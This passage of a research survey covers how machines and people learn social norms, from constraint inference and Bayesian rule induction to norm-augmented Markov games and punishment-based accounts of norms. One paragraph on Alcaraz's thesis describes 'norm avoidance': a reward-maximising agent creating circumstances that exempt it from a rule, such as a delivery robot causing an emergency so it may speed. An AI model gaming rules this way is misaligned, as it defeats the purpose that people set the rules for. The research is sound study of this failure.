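Malle and colleagues count giving up a more attractive alternative as a sign of a norm. People who walk round a lawn, for example, give up a shorter path, which is evidence of a norm even though nobody corrects them. In 2019, Malle and colleagues wrote that no existing norm-learning algorithm could use such evidence, because the learner would have to infer people's goals and compare what they did with what they could have done.

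In the same year, Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry proposed a method for part of this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers now call this line of work inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The learner already knows the demonstrators' reward function and looks for the constraints that would explain why they didn't collect more reward. Given a set of constraints *C*, the probability of a path ξ is

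P(ξ | *C*) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(*C*)

if the path breaks no constraint, and zero if it does. R(ξ) is the path's total reward, β has the same meaning as in standard IRL, and Z(*C*) is the sum of exp(β R) over all the allowed paths. Ruling out a path that nobody took makes Z smaller, which makes the paths people did take more probable. The best constraint to add is therefore the one that removes the most probability from paths that nobody took.

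Suppose crossing the lawn has a reward of −10 and walking round it has a reward of −18, with β = 0.1. Without any constraint, the probability that one person walks round is 31%, and the probability that ten people in a row do is less than one in 100,000. If crossing is forbidden, both probabilities are 100%, so a learner that sees ten people in a row walk round infers a ban.

This inference depends on knowing the demonstrators' goals. The reward function here counts steps but not wet shoes. If the ten people disliked wet grass, the learner would still infer a ban, because it attributes every unexplained detour to a constraint. The method separates constraints from preferences by taking the preferences as given, so it can't determine which of the two explains the detour. A constraint may also have nothing to do with other people, since a ditch across the lawn that is missing from the learner's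 map would produce the same records.

Adding constraints that nobody broke never makes the records less probable, so the learner needs a stopping rule. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next would improve the fit too little. In 2021, Shehryar Malik and colleagues extended the approach to larger and continuous environments by representing the constraints with a neural network. David Lindner and colleagues later dropped the assumption that rewards are known. Their method uses safe demonstrations from several tasks to infer which behaviour is safe under constraints common to all of them. Having different goals helps because a dislike specific to one task is less likely to explain a detour that people make in all of them, although people can also have the same dislike across tasks.

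### What is normal and what is normative

Language can distinguish descriptive norms ("people here walk round the lawn") from injunctive norms ("you should walk round the lawn"). In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus (2021) developed a theory of norm learning in which a system learns both kinds from ordinary sentences and represents them separately. Such a system can represent a norm that people mostly break but still say should be followed.

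People can teach bad norms to a machine that learns from testimony. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (2023), Olson and Forbus gave their system fixed moral prohibitions and rules for drawing conclusions from them. The system could still learn conventions from testimony, and it reached correct moral judgements even when the testimony opposed them. This protection requires designers to decide in advance which norms no community may overturn.

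### Learned rules inside reinforcement learning

Recent work uses explicit rules to restrict which actions a reinforcement learner may try. Scheutz and Little's agent learns these rules from demonstrations. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a given state, the agent records that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it records all of them as permitted. It treats any action that no demonstrator took as forbidden. Reinforcement learning then only has to choose among the permitted actions.

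Scheutz and Little tested their method in a simulated supermarket, where the agent had to fetch a shopping basket. From 1,000 demonstrations, the agent learned an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 relevant positions. It completed the task almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. On the full shopping task, an ordinary learner could commit more than fifty violations per attempt early in training. Their method avoids violations while learning, as long as the demonstrators never break a norm and actions always have the expected result.

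The gains are real, but most of the 278 "obligations" probably aren't norms, since nobody has a duty to turn north beside a particular shelf, for example. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their agent treats as obligatory may only be the best one. The demonstrators were reinforcement learners that lost a point at every step, which favored short routes, and the agent would record that preference as duties. The demonstrators had also been penalized by programs that check for violations such as shoplifting or bumping into people, so the designers had written down the norms beforehand.

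A second algorithm looks for more general obligations by comparing what changes between places that all the demonstrators visit. From two shopping trips, it derived obligations to get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. These obligations mix a norm, paying, with the shoppers' own goal of putting food in the basket.

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), combines norms with arguments about whether they apply in the current situation. Advisors representing different stakeholders, such as the user, the police or the manufacturer, exchange these arguments and supervise a reinforcement learner. One argument can defeat a norm, as an emergency might defeat a speed limit, and another can restore it. Because writing these arguments by hand would be laborious, Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

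Exceptions create a problem that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. An agent that maximises reward may learn to exploit the norms, for instance by creating circumstances where a norm no longer applies. A delivery robot that is allowed to speed in an emergency would have a reason to cause one. It would be following every rule as written, but people who accept a speed limit don't usually look for ways to escape it. The thesis proposes and tests ways to reduce norm avoidance.

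### The choice of vocabulary

A rule learner can only find rules that its vocabulary can express. Tan and colleagues' robot could use ownership, colour, location and similar properties that its sensors could detect. It could not learn a norm about borrowing, because its rules could not refer to time, and it could only learn norms for its own actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz also restricted the form of the rules by searching for "always" formulas. One objection is that the designers make the main discovery before learning begins, when they decide which distinctions could matter.

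The objection also applies to reward learning, where designers choose the features. An explicit vocabulary at least lets people see that choice. If a robot explains that it left a tool alone because the tool was red, someone can point out that colour is irrelevant. But a learner that lacks the right concept usually finds the best substitute it can express instead of reporting that it found no rule. If one person's tools all happen to be red, a rule based on colour may work until that person gets a tool of a different colour.

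Designers can also take the vocabulary from the community. The fourteen actions in Sarathy and colleagues' survey came from what earlier participants had typed in their own words. Tan and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn new actions and objects from instruction, and Scheutz and Little propose consulting a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, about situations that the demonstrations don't cover. These methods widen the range of norms that a learner can find, but they make the search harder. The number of temporal-logic formulas grows exponentially with their length, and each new concept adds more candidates that fit the same evidence. Tan and colleagues' robot learned wrong rules from sparse data even with a small vocabulary, so a larger one would need more corrections or better evidence to be useful.

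## Inferring a shared set of rules by Bayesian induction

Rule induction means working out which candidate rules best explain the observations. Bayes' theorem suits this task because it gives more weight to rules that make the observations probable than to rules that merely allow them.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues had already applied this idea to people in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). They argued that Bayesian learning can explain some of the fine distinctions people draw between right and wrong. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes the experiments. Participants saw examples in which someone broke a rule by causing an outcome. They applied the rule to others who caused similar outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent one. They extended the rule to omissions only if the examples included some.

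### Why the narrower rule gains

The explanation rests on the "size principle", which *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, never getting a number above five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls. But a six-sided die gives each number one time in six, and a ten-sided die one time in ten, so the twelve rolls are (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as probable with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

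The same reasoning applies to rules if the examples are a random sample of everything that would break the rule. The probability of *n* examples is then

P(examples | rule) = (1 / size)ⁿ

where the size is the range of cases the rule covers. A narrow rule spreads its probability over fewer cases, so it gains on a broader one with every example that fits both.

*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) tested this with 480 adults and 120 children. Participants saw an island with about a hundred inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video then labelled four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. Participants judged whether the rule also applied to ribbon wearers in the other group.

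If the first group makes up 20% of the islanders, each example is five times as probable under a rule for that group alone as under a rule for everyone, and four examples together are 625 times as probable. If the group makes up 80%, four examples are only 2.4 times as probable under the narrower rule. The table compares adults' judgements with the predictions of a Bayesian learner that starts with equal belief in both rules.

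| Share of islanders in the first group | Predicted to apply the rule to everyone | Adults who applied it to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The adults responded to group size as the formula predicts, though less strongly, and they extended the rule more often than it predicts. Children aged seven and eight also took group size into account, but those aged five and six mostly applied the rule to everyone regardless of group size. People seem to have a prior belief that rules are general, which evidence must overcome.

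Earlier learning could supply such priors. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) note that participants in the 2016 experiments needed only one example to conclude that a rule covered acts but not omissions. They suggest that people come to expect new rules to be about acts because most of the rules they learn are.

*Learning social rules* argues that this is a sensible way to learn arbitrary rules, but that people can also ask what a moral rule is for. If the purpose of voting rights applies equally to women, a rule that gives the vote only to men is too narrow, however well it fits the examples. May adds that the learner's evidence is mostly what parents or society treat as violations, which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. Neither point is a problem for a newcomer who only wants to know which rules are in force.

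A greater difficulty for the newcomer is that people in most communities mainly comply and nobody labels what they do, whereas these participants saw labelled violations. Labelled violations favour the narrowest ban that covers them, but compliance favours the broadest ban that nobody breaks. This preference for a broad ban arises because, as in Scobee and Sastry's method, ruling out routes that nobody takes makes the routes people do take more probable.

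### Norms and desires as two causes of action

To learn from unlabelled behaviour, a newcomer has to decide how much of it reflects norms and how much reflects personal desires. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, proposed that people do this by assuming that norms are shared and desires are individual. If one person carries a tray across a cafeteria, that person may enjoy tidying up. If several people do it, each could have a private reason, but a single norm would explain everyone's behaviour.

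Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans about two stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who is watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, someone drops paper in the street. Participants estimated how likely it was that a norm existed, that each person in the story wanted the tray returned or the paper dropped, and that each would act in a certain way.

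The researchers compared three accounts of how people might connect norms, desires and action. In the first, norms and desires are independent causes of action. In the second, norms affect action only by changing what people want. In the third, norms can affect action both directly and by changing what people want.

Participants' estimates contradicted both of the simpler accounts. They thought Bailey was more likely to want to return the tray if there was a norm, so they didn't treat desires as independent of norms. Even when the researchers told them what Bailey wanted, they still thought a norm made returning the tray more likely. In the tray story, though, the simpler accounts predicted people's final judgements slightly better than the third one, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 against 0.94. Tan and Ong suspected that people's ideas about norms vary too much for one account to fit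 everyone.

### Adding norms to a Markov game

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who had also worked on the robot that learned who owns what, and Ninell Oldenburg then built the same assumption into simulated agents. They call their framework a norm-augmented Markov game, which is a Markov game in which each agent also has beliefs about which norms hold and some motivation to follow them.

A norm ν is a function that takes an agent's history *h* and returns 0 if the history complies with the norm and 1 if it violates it. Each agent starts with a prior belief in every candidate norm:

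P(ν) = P( average compliance with ν ≥ 1 − ε )

The average covers all agents and time steps, and ε is the maximum allowed rate of violations. With ε = 0.05, for example, believing in a norm means believing that agents comply with it at least 95% of the time. The prior for a set of norms is the product of the priors for its members.

This definition leaves out the second half of Malle and colleagues' definition, which requires that enough people demand the behaviour. An agent in this model could believe that a norm exists even if nobody would mind it being broken. It would also have to deny that a norm exists if most people break it but still insist on it.

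Beliefs about norms affect choice through the reward function. An agent's total reward is its ordinary reward minus the expected cost of violations:

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) C(ν) ν(*h*)

The sum runs over all candidate norms, and C(ν) is the violation cost, which represents how motivated the agent is to comply with a norm it believes in. Suppose an apple is worth 1, picking it subtracts 0.01, and the violation cost is 1. An agent that believes there is a 50% chance that the apple is off limits expects 1 − 0.01 − 0.5 = 0.49 from taking it, so it takes the apple. An agent that is certain of the norm expects 1 − 0.01 − 1 = −0.01, so it leaves the apple.

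Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call a situation a normative equilibrium if all the agents have the same beliefs about the norms, expect to comply at the required rate, and would gain nothing by changing their behaviour. A set of norms will be stable if the agents are confident enough in it and violation costs are high enough. Even useless norms can be stable, because agents that believe in them will accept losses to follow them.

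### Two kinds of norm and two ways of planning

The agents live in a grid world built from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments from Google DeepMind, and are rewarded for eating apples. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as a river gets dirty, so the community does badly if everyone picks apples and nobody cleans the river. Coloured areas mark each agent's land, and an agent's appearance identifies it as a farmer, a cleaner or an "egalitarian". Norms can refer to the colours, which don't physically restrict the agents.

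A prohibition consists of a type of action and an effect that the action must not have. For example, agents may not move onto a square if it holds apples and lies on someone else's land. An obligation consists of a condition that triggers it, a result that the agent must bring about, and a time limit. For instance, when more than 30% of the river is dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Either type of rule could in principle be written as the other, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found it more natural to write lasting limits as prohibitions and tasks as obligations.

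Obligations are harder to plan for because their negative consequences come later. The agents therefore switch between two modes. In the first, they collect apples and account for the penalty for breaking prohibitions, but ignore obligations. When something triggers an obligation, they switch to planning the most efficient way to fulfil it, still taking prohibitions into account. Fulfilling the obligation brings a reward of 1, and apples bring no reward until then. If several obligations come up, the agent handles them in order.

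The two types of norm thus affect agents' choices differently. Violating a prohibition carries a penalty that a large enough reward could outweigh. An active obligation completely overrides the agent's own interests, so a cleaner on its way to the river won't stop to eat. The agents also can't prepare for an obligation before something triggers it, as a person might by saving for a bill.

Agents that are unsure about the norms use one of two shortcuts instead of calculating the expected cost exactly. With thresholding, an agent complies with every norm it believes with probability at least 0.95 and ignores the rest. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, complies with them for ten or fifteen steps, then draws again. Sampling leads agents to try out norms they consider unlikely.

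### Updating belief in each norm

The experiments used 68 candidate norms, which can form about 300 billion billion sets. To avoid comparing all of them, the learner keeps a separate belief about each norm. For each one, it uses the same choice formula as standard IRL to calculate how probable the other agents' actions would be if that norm were the only one in force, then updates its belief with Bayes' rule.

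Suppose the learner gives a ban on taking apples from other agents' land a prior of 0.05, which was the starting value for every candidate. It then watches an agent pass such an apple. It expects the agent to leave the apple alone with probability 0.9 if the ban holds and 0.3 if it doesn't. If the agent leaves it alone, belief in the ban rises to

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.14

After a second, third and fourth avoidance, the learner's belief in the rule rises to 0.32, 0.59 and 0.81. If someone then takes an apple, which has a probability of 0.1 if the rule exists and 0.7 if it doesn't, belief falls to about 0.38. Without that violation, two more avoidances would have raised belief past 0.95, and the learner would have started to comply.

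The evidence for a norm comes from behaviour that self-interest doesn't explain. If the apples were so far away that agents would leave them alone 85% of the time even without a ban, four avoidances would raise the learner's belief in the ban only from 0.05 to 0.06. As in Scobee and Sastry's constraint learning, the learner must know how much agents want an apple to judge how surprising it is that they leave one. Unlike in their method, a violation lowers the learner's belief in the norm gradually instead of ruling the norm out.

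With a low prior, the agents treat everything as permitted until they have evidence to the contrary. This is similar to the "principle of liberty" that Nichols attributes to people in *Rational rules*, the principle that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed.

### Learning from experienced agents

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did four experiments, with 13 runs per condition. In the first, one learner joined three experienced agents, one in each role, for 300 steps. The experienced agents were certain of five norms, including the ban on taking apples from other agents' land, a ban on depleting the orchard, the cleaner's duty to clean, and the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner.

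The learner acquired most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas agents without a model of the world have needed millions to learn norms from sanctions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because this learner started with an accurate model of its environment, knowledge of what the others wanted, and a list of candidate norms that included the correct ones. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that it also needs more computation at each step.

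The farmer's duty to pay was the exception. After 300 steps, the learner's average belief in it was only 0.4. To pay, a farmer had to chase a moving cleaner and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude wrongly that there was no such duty.

In further runs, the researchers varied the number of active norms and counted a norm as learned once the learner's belief in it reached 0.95. Recall is the share of active norms that were learned, and precision is the share of learned norms that were active.

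| Active norms | Precision, 75 steps | Recall, 75 steps | Precision, 300 steps | Recall, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

The final figures imply that with five active norms, the learner accepted about thirteen, of which about four were real. With one active norm, it accepted nine or ten. Precision fell during the runs as the learner saw more evidence and accepted more false norms, so the errors came from misinterpreting evidence rather than from having too little.

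The second experiment compared communities in which the experienced agents followed all five norms with communities in which they followed none. Agents in the communities with norms collected more total reward, and few of their apple fields dried up, whereas the share of dried-up fields rose quickly in the other communities. The cleaning duties helped most, while bans on picking apples where few were left had little effect, possibly because the apples agents gave up offset the benefit. The result shows that the norms were useful in this world, but it is weaker evidence about learning, since three of the four agents knew the norms from the start.

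### Passing norms on, and starting without any

The third experiment tested whether norms survive when the agents who know them die. It used six agents with staggered ages, two in each role. When one died, a newcomer with the same role replaced it and started with a belief of 0.05 in every norm. Three experienced agents were present at the start, and all agents used sampling to decide which norms to follow.

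The ban on eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably persist even when agents lived for 600 steps, and the community eventually forgot all its original ones. This surprised Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, because learners in the first experiment had learned most obligations within 300 steps.

They suggest two reasons. First, a newcomer could learn the ban from all five of the other agents, but could learn the duties of its own role only from the one other agent in that role. Second, agents drew a new sample of norms every ten steps. If an agent's belief in a duty is 0.8 and the task extends over three samples, the chance that all three include the duty is 0.8³, or about 51%. If a later sample omits the duty, the agent gives up partway and goes back to collecting apples. Observers then have less evidence that the duty exists, so the next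 generation believes in it less and abandons it more often.

The fourth experiment started with three learners and no established norms. Belief in some norms gradually rose, and the agents came to agree on them without any sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan measured agreement with the geometric mean of the agents' beliefs, which stays low if even one agent is unconvinced. For beliefs of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.65 but the geometric mean is 0.36. The geometric mean eventually rose sharply for the leading norms.

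Many of these norms had no use. In eight of the thirteen runs, agents came to believe that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty. In six runs, they adopted a ban on moving while facing east, and in four a ban on moving while facing west. At least one common norm was useful. In eight runs, agents concluded that egalitarians should clean the river when more than 30% of it is dirty.

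Sampling helps explain this. With 68 candidates and a prior of 0.05 for each, an agent starts by trying three or four norms at random. If it stands still while facing east, the other agents can't easily explain this by its interest in apples, so their belief in the norm rises and they become more likely to try it too. Violation costs then keep the norm in place. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect agents to settle on more useful norms if they choose more strategically which ones to follow. They also mention that useless norms may help stabilise a normative system, an idea other researchers have developed in detail.

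*Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) reports five studies in which a total of 3,688 people passed information along chains. The results supported the idea that slight biases in how people teach and draw conclusions can produce rules about what is forbidden, required or allowed as information is passed on repeatedly. This makes it more plausible that inference alone can create norms, although the simulated agents relied on trying norms out and the people in the chains relied on teaching.

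### What the learner takes for granted

Three assumptions make this kind of learning fast, and each of them also produces errors.

The learner assumes that everyone follows the same norms, so it can count every agent's behaviour as evidence about a single set of rules instead of inferring a separate set for each agent. This helped the apple ban spread rapidly, because a newcomer could learn it from five others at once. But the learner can also mistake other things the agents have in common for norms. The experienced agents kept the river clean, so they never moved beside it when it was very dirty, and the learner concluded that doing so was forbidden. A likely reason is that such a ban would give agents a motive to clean, so it helps to explain the cleaning.

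Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions" and say that a better learner should recognise them. Such errors could do harm, because if the river became dirty, agents who believed in the ban would stand still instead of cleaning it.

The learner also assumes that the others know the norms for certain, though they may be unsure and acting on their best guesses. Inferring each agent's beliefs about the norms, and perhaps its beliefs about the others' beliefs, would be far more complicated than inferring the norms directly. The assumption is nearly true when most agents are experienced, but when all of them are learning, each mistakes the others' experiments for expert knowledge, so a norm that one agent tries out at random can become a norm that everyone believes in. The assumption also makes a farmer who knows its duty but can't catch the cleaner look much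 like a farmer with no duty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan accept that learners should distinguish the two cases, since people regard many obligations as binding even when they are hard to fulfil.

Finally, the model keeps each agent's desires separate from the norms, so the learner can treat an apple left behind as evidence of a norm. However, this separation is built into the model rather than learned. All the agents in the experiments valued apples equally, and the learner used that value to predict what the others would do. It never had to work out whether an agent left an apple because of a norm or a dislike of apples. Like Scobee and Sastry's method, it would probably have mistaken a shared dislike for a ban.

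The separation of norms from desires also differs from how people think. The model treats them as independent causes of action, which is the first account that Tan and Ong tested, but their participants believed that a norm can change what people want. A learner that ignores this could misjudge someone who returns trays out of habit and would keep doing so in a cafeteria with no norm of returning them.

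The learner also infers false norms because it takes the shortcut of updating its belief in each norm separately. If cleaners clean whenever more than 30% of the river is dirty, they also clean whenever more than 40% is dirty. The candidate norms included seven such thresholds. If the learner compared whole sets of norms, the 40% rule would add nothing, because the 30% rule already explains the cleaning. Instead, it tests each rule as if it were the only one and can end up accepting all seven. The duplicates lower its precision but are mostly harmless, because an agent that follows the 30% rule already complies with the others. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest estimating the norms individually first, then combining the estimates into beliefs about whole sets.

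They also see sanctions as a natural addition, because a sanction gives agents evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply. Their list already included a duty to sanction violators, although the experiments contained no sanctions. They note that people consider what a learned norm is for and make exceptions when it doesn't serve that purpose, which is close to the objection in *Learning social rules*.

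### Compliance as evidence for language models

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan proposed that language models could replace the fixed list of candidates. A model could suggest which norms are likely before the learner observes anything, or judge whether a behaviour complies with a norm written in ordinary language. This would let the learner consider norms its designers hadn't thought of.

Recent results suggest that language models are not yet good at the other half of the task, updating on what they see. Li and colleagues found that models' beliefs about a hidden norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, and less after they saw someone else receive a sanction. Seeing others comply hardly helped, although this is the evidence the Bayesian learner uses. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over 56 steps, it saw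 other agents make 173 unsanctioned moves that broke this supposed rule. It gave up the belief only after receiving a sanction for a move of its own.

A Bayesian learner would have dropped the idea much sooner. If the rule made each of those moves only half as likely, ten of them would reduce a belief in the rule from 0.95 to about 0.02. The language model had the harder task of inventing its own hypotheses, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner chose from a list, but that doesn't explain why it kept a hypothesis that the available evidence contradicted. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on choosing permitted actions and judging other agents' behaviour, it completed more episodes without violations, but it still almost never revised its beliefs after watching others.

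## Norms as a group's classification of punishable acts

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, norms could last without anyone enforcing them, because the model gave agents a built-in penalty for breaking any norm they believed in. In the account of the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, which assumes no such penalty, self-interested people follow norms because other group members would punish them if they didn't.

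The basic concept is classification, which means labelling behaviour as punishable or not punishable. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, compare this to a spam filter, which labels every e-mail as spam or not spam. A group has a norm when its members label some behaviour the same way, reliably punish it if it is labelled punishable, and mostly avoid such behaviour as a result. The group's labels can differ from any one member's opinion. Someone who sees no harm in crossing a lawn may still frown at a colleague who does it, because people there treat crossing as punishable.

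### Why the account starts with punishment

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that punishment is a better starting point for a theory of norms than compliance, which most theories try to explain. If people can count on punishment for certain acts, self-interest is enough to make them comply.

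Hadfield and Weingast object to assuming that people like following rules, because that doesn't explain why they like it. Starting with norms themselves would have a similar problem, because the idea of a norm already includes both a classification and an expectation of what happens to violators. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell assume self-interest without claiming that people are really so calculating, because they think any lasting arrangement must reasonably serve the people who live under it.

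Punishment here means any sanction, however mild, but the account focuses on punishment by third parties, people the violation did not harm. A third party acts on the group's classification, whereas a victim who retaliates may be acting on a private sense of right and wrong. The account therefore has to explain why anyone would take the trouble to punish a wrong done to someone else, and how people come to punish the same acts.

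### A boycott by two buyers

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, answer both questions with a model of two buyers who regularly buy from the same seller and pay in advance. The seller can sometimes save money by delivering something a buyer considers a breach of contract. No court can intervene, and a buyer can respond only by refusing to buy in the next period.

Suppose the price is 10 and a proper delivery costs the seller 6. The seller earns 4 on each sale and saves 6 by breaching. If one buyer boycotts, the seller loses 4, so breaching still pays. If both do, the seller loses 8, so it doesn't. In general, only a joint boycott works when

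δP / (1 + δ) < *c* < 2δP / (1 + 2δ)

where P is the price, *c* is the cost of delivery, and δ is the value of a profit in the next period relative to the same profit now.

Each buyer also judges deliveries by standards that nobody else can observe. One may object to late delivery and the other to poor packaging. To act together, they need a shared classification from a third party, such as village elders or a merchants' guild, and it won't match either buyer's own judgement exactly.

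Whether a boycott is worthwhile for a buyer depends on how well the group's shared classification of breaches matches the deliveries that buyer objects to. Suppose a good is worth 15 to the buyer, its price is 10, and the seller can breach 20% of the time. Without any deterrence, the buyer gains 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 per period on average. If the threat of a boycott prevented every breach, the gain would be 5. If the shared classification covered only half of the deliveries the buyer objects to, the gain would be 3.5.

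With δ = 0.9, a buyer who joins an existing boycott benefits if the classification covers at least about 7% of the deliveries that buyer objects to. The buyer who starts the boycott needs broader coverage, because they must forgo two purchases without knowing whether the other buyer will join. If there is a 50% chance that the other buyer joins, the classification must cover about 31%.

Once the joint boycott works, each buyer also has a reason to punish breaches against the other, because doing so protects their own future deliveries. A buyer who failed to punish a breach would signal that the classification no longer served their interests. The other buyer would then expect no further support and stop boycotting too, and the seller could breach freely.

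Norms and preferences are distinct in the model. The buyers' preferences concern the goods they receive, and the norm is the classification they both use to decide when to boycott. Neither buyer values the norm for its own sake.

### What the classification must be like

When nobody in a group announces which acts are punishable, newcomers have to work it out by asking people or by watching what they do, avoid and punish. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell suggest that small foraging bands managed without such announcements for much of human history, but that larger and more varied groups disagree more often and need an identifiable authority to settle doubtful cases.

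Hadfield and Weingast derive the qualities of such an authority from what would keep people willing to punish:

- Its classifications must be public and clear, and it must be able to settle ambiguities, because a buyer who boycotts has to be confident that the other buyer will reach the same verdict.
- They must be stable for long enough to repay the cost of a boycott. A seller only needs to know the rules for the current delivery, but a buyer forgoes a purchase now for the sake of many later ones.
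- Its principles must be general enough for people to predict how it would classify new cases.
- Its reasoning must be neutral, since people would otherwise have to guess whose interests it favours.
- It must hear evidence from the people affected, because only they know some of the circumstances that matter to them.

Legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller had already listed many of these qualities as marks of law. Hadfield and Weingast add an explanation that doesn't assume anyone cares about fairness. They acknowledge an unattractive consequence, which is that the classification only has to serve the people whose help is needed for effective punishment. If two members of an elite can deter the seller by themselves, the rules may offer a peasant no protection.

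An authority may also have limited power over norms that people already follow. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell cite research by Sarah Mathew and colleagues among the Turkana, a herding people in Kenya whose elders could classify new situations but had little or no ability to change long-standing norms.

### An agent that learns what its group punishes

Hadfield and Weingast's buyers can look up the classification. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated agents that are not programmed with any rules about which acts are wrong and have to learn the classification while they are also creating it.

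The agents punish others by "zapping" them with a short-range beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it zapped. Zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping counts as approval. Every agent receives all these records.

Each agent uses the records to train its own classifier, a neural network that takes a scene as input and predicts whether the group would punish the agent in it. Because zaps are rare, training gives zaps and non-zaps equal total weight. A prediction above 0.5 therefore means the scene is more typical of zaps than of non-zaps, even if most agents in such scenes go unpunished.

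The agent then receives an extra reward that depends on its prediction Ψ:

- +α if it zaps when Ψ is at least 0.5
- −β if it zaps when Ψ is below 0.5
- 0 if it doesn't zap

In the main experiments, β was twice α, so the penalty for punishing against the group's pattern was twice the reward for punishing in line with it. The agent learns by reinforcement to maximise its ordinary reward from the environment plus these rewards and penalties. It receives no reward for complying, but it has a reason to avoid acts that others punish by zapping. A first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards removes it for another 25 and deducts 10 points.

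Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two environments where everyone benefits from coordination but each agent would rather leave the work to others. In the first, sixteen agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster as its share of the patches rises. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. In the second, agents must clean up two types of pollution before apples will grow, but no apples appear if they clean both equally. In both environments, an agent's colour shows what work it last did, and agents that have just been eating turn grey.

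The comparison groups used the same learning algorithm without the reward for punishing in line with the group. Over 20 runs with berries and 10 with pollution, the groups with the reward coordinated better and earned more in total. These totals included the harm from zaps but excluded the extra reward for punishing, so that reward didn't inflate the gain. Less punishment doesn't explain the gain either, since the groups with the reward zapped about as often with berries and more often with pollution. But they zapped more selectively, which put idle agents and those planting the wrong colour at greater risk of being zapped.

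Some groups coordinated on planting blue berries although every agent preferred red or green, so their norm clearly didn't reflect a shared preference. This happened when agents chanced to plant blue early on and punished those who did no planting. The classifiers learned that pattern, and the reward reinforced it.

In further tests with the pollution environment, agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves did better than the comparison groups but worse than agents with access to all the records. Agents whose classifiers kept learning throughout did well at first and then got much worse. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that once punishment had eliminated a behaviour, the classifiers received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as punishable. They had avoided this in the main experiments by freezing the classifiers after 50 million steps, but freezing also stops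 an agent from learning that the norm has changed.

### How people learn to punish

Désilets, Brisson and colleagues found in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) that people also adjust how they punish norm violations by observing others. They had 314 people in Quebec read 17 short descriptions of norm violations, such as swearing in a children's daycare centre. Participants rated how inappropriate each behaviour was and said whether they would do nothing, gossip about the person, avoid the person in future, or make a derogatory remark.

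Participants then read 22 new descriptions, guessed how someone else had responded to each, and saw that person's answer. The answers were real, but the researchers had selected them so that 15 of the 22 showed the same punishment: gossip for one group, avoidance for another and confrontation for the third. Finally, participants judged the original 17 violations again.

Each group moved towards the punishment it had seen most often. For a violation of average severity, the estimated probability of choosing gossip rose from 2.6% to 6.0% in the group that had seen mostly gossip, and by about one percentage point in the other two. The changes in the groups that had seen mostly avoidance or mostly confrontation were smaller, and each was significantly larger than the change in only one of the other two groups. Participants had seen different violations in the middle stage, so they must have learned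 a general way of responding instead of copying responses to particular acts.

The study supports one part of the account, that people adjust their punishments toward those of others. It provides less evidence about how they learn which acts are punishable, because participants' ratings of the violations didn't change overall. The effects were small, participants responded to imagined situations, and 293 of them were women. Every group saw mostly punishment, so the study can't show how much of the general rise in punishment came from observing others.

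The results are also relevant to Vinitsky and colleagues' decision to count a missing punishment as approval. Before observing anyone, participants chose to do nothing in 73% of cases, even though they rated the behaviour as somewhat inappropriate on average. A single failure to punish is therefore poor evidence that an act is acceptable. But participants were much more likely to ignore violations they considered mild (the correlation between a violation's average rating and the share of people who would ignore it was −0.94). A learner that had seen enough cases could still rank acts by how often people punish them.

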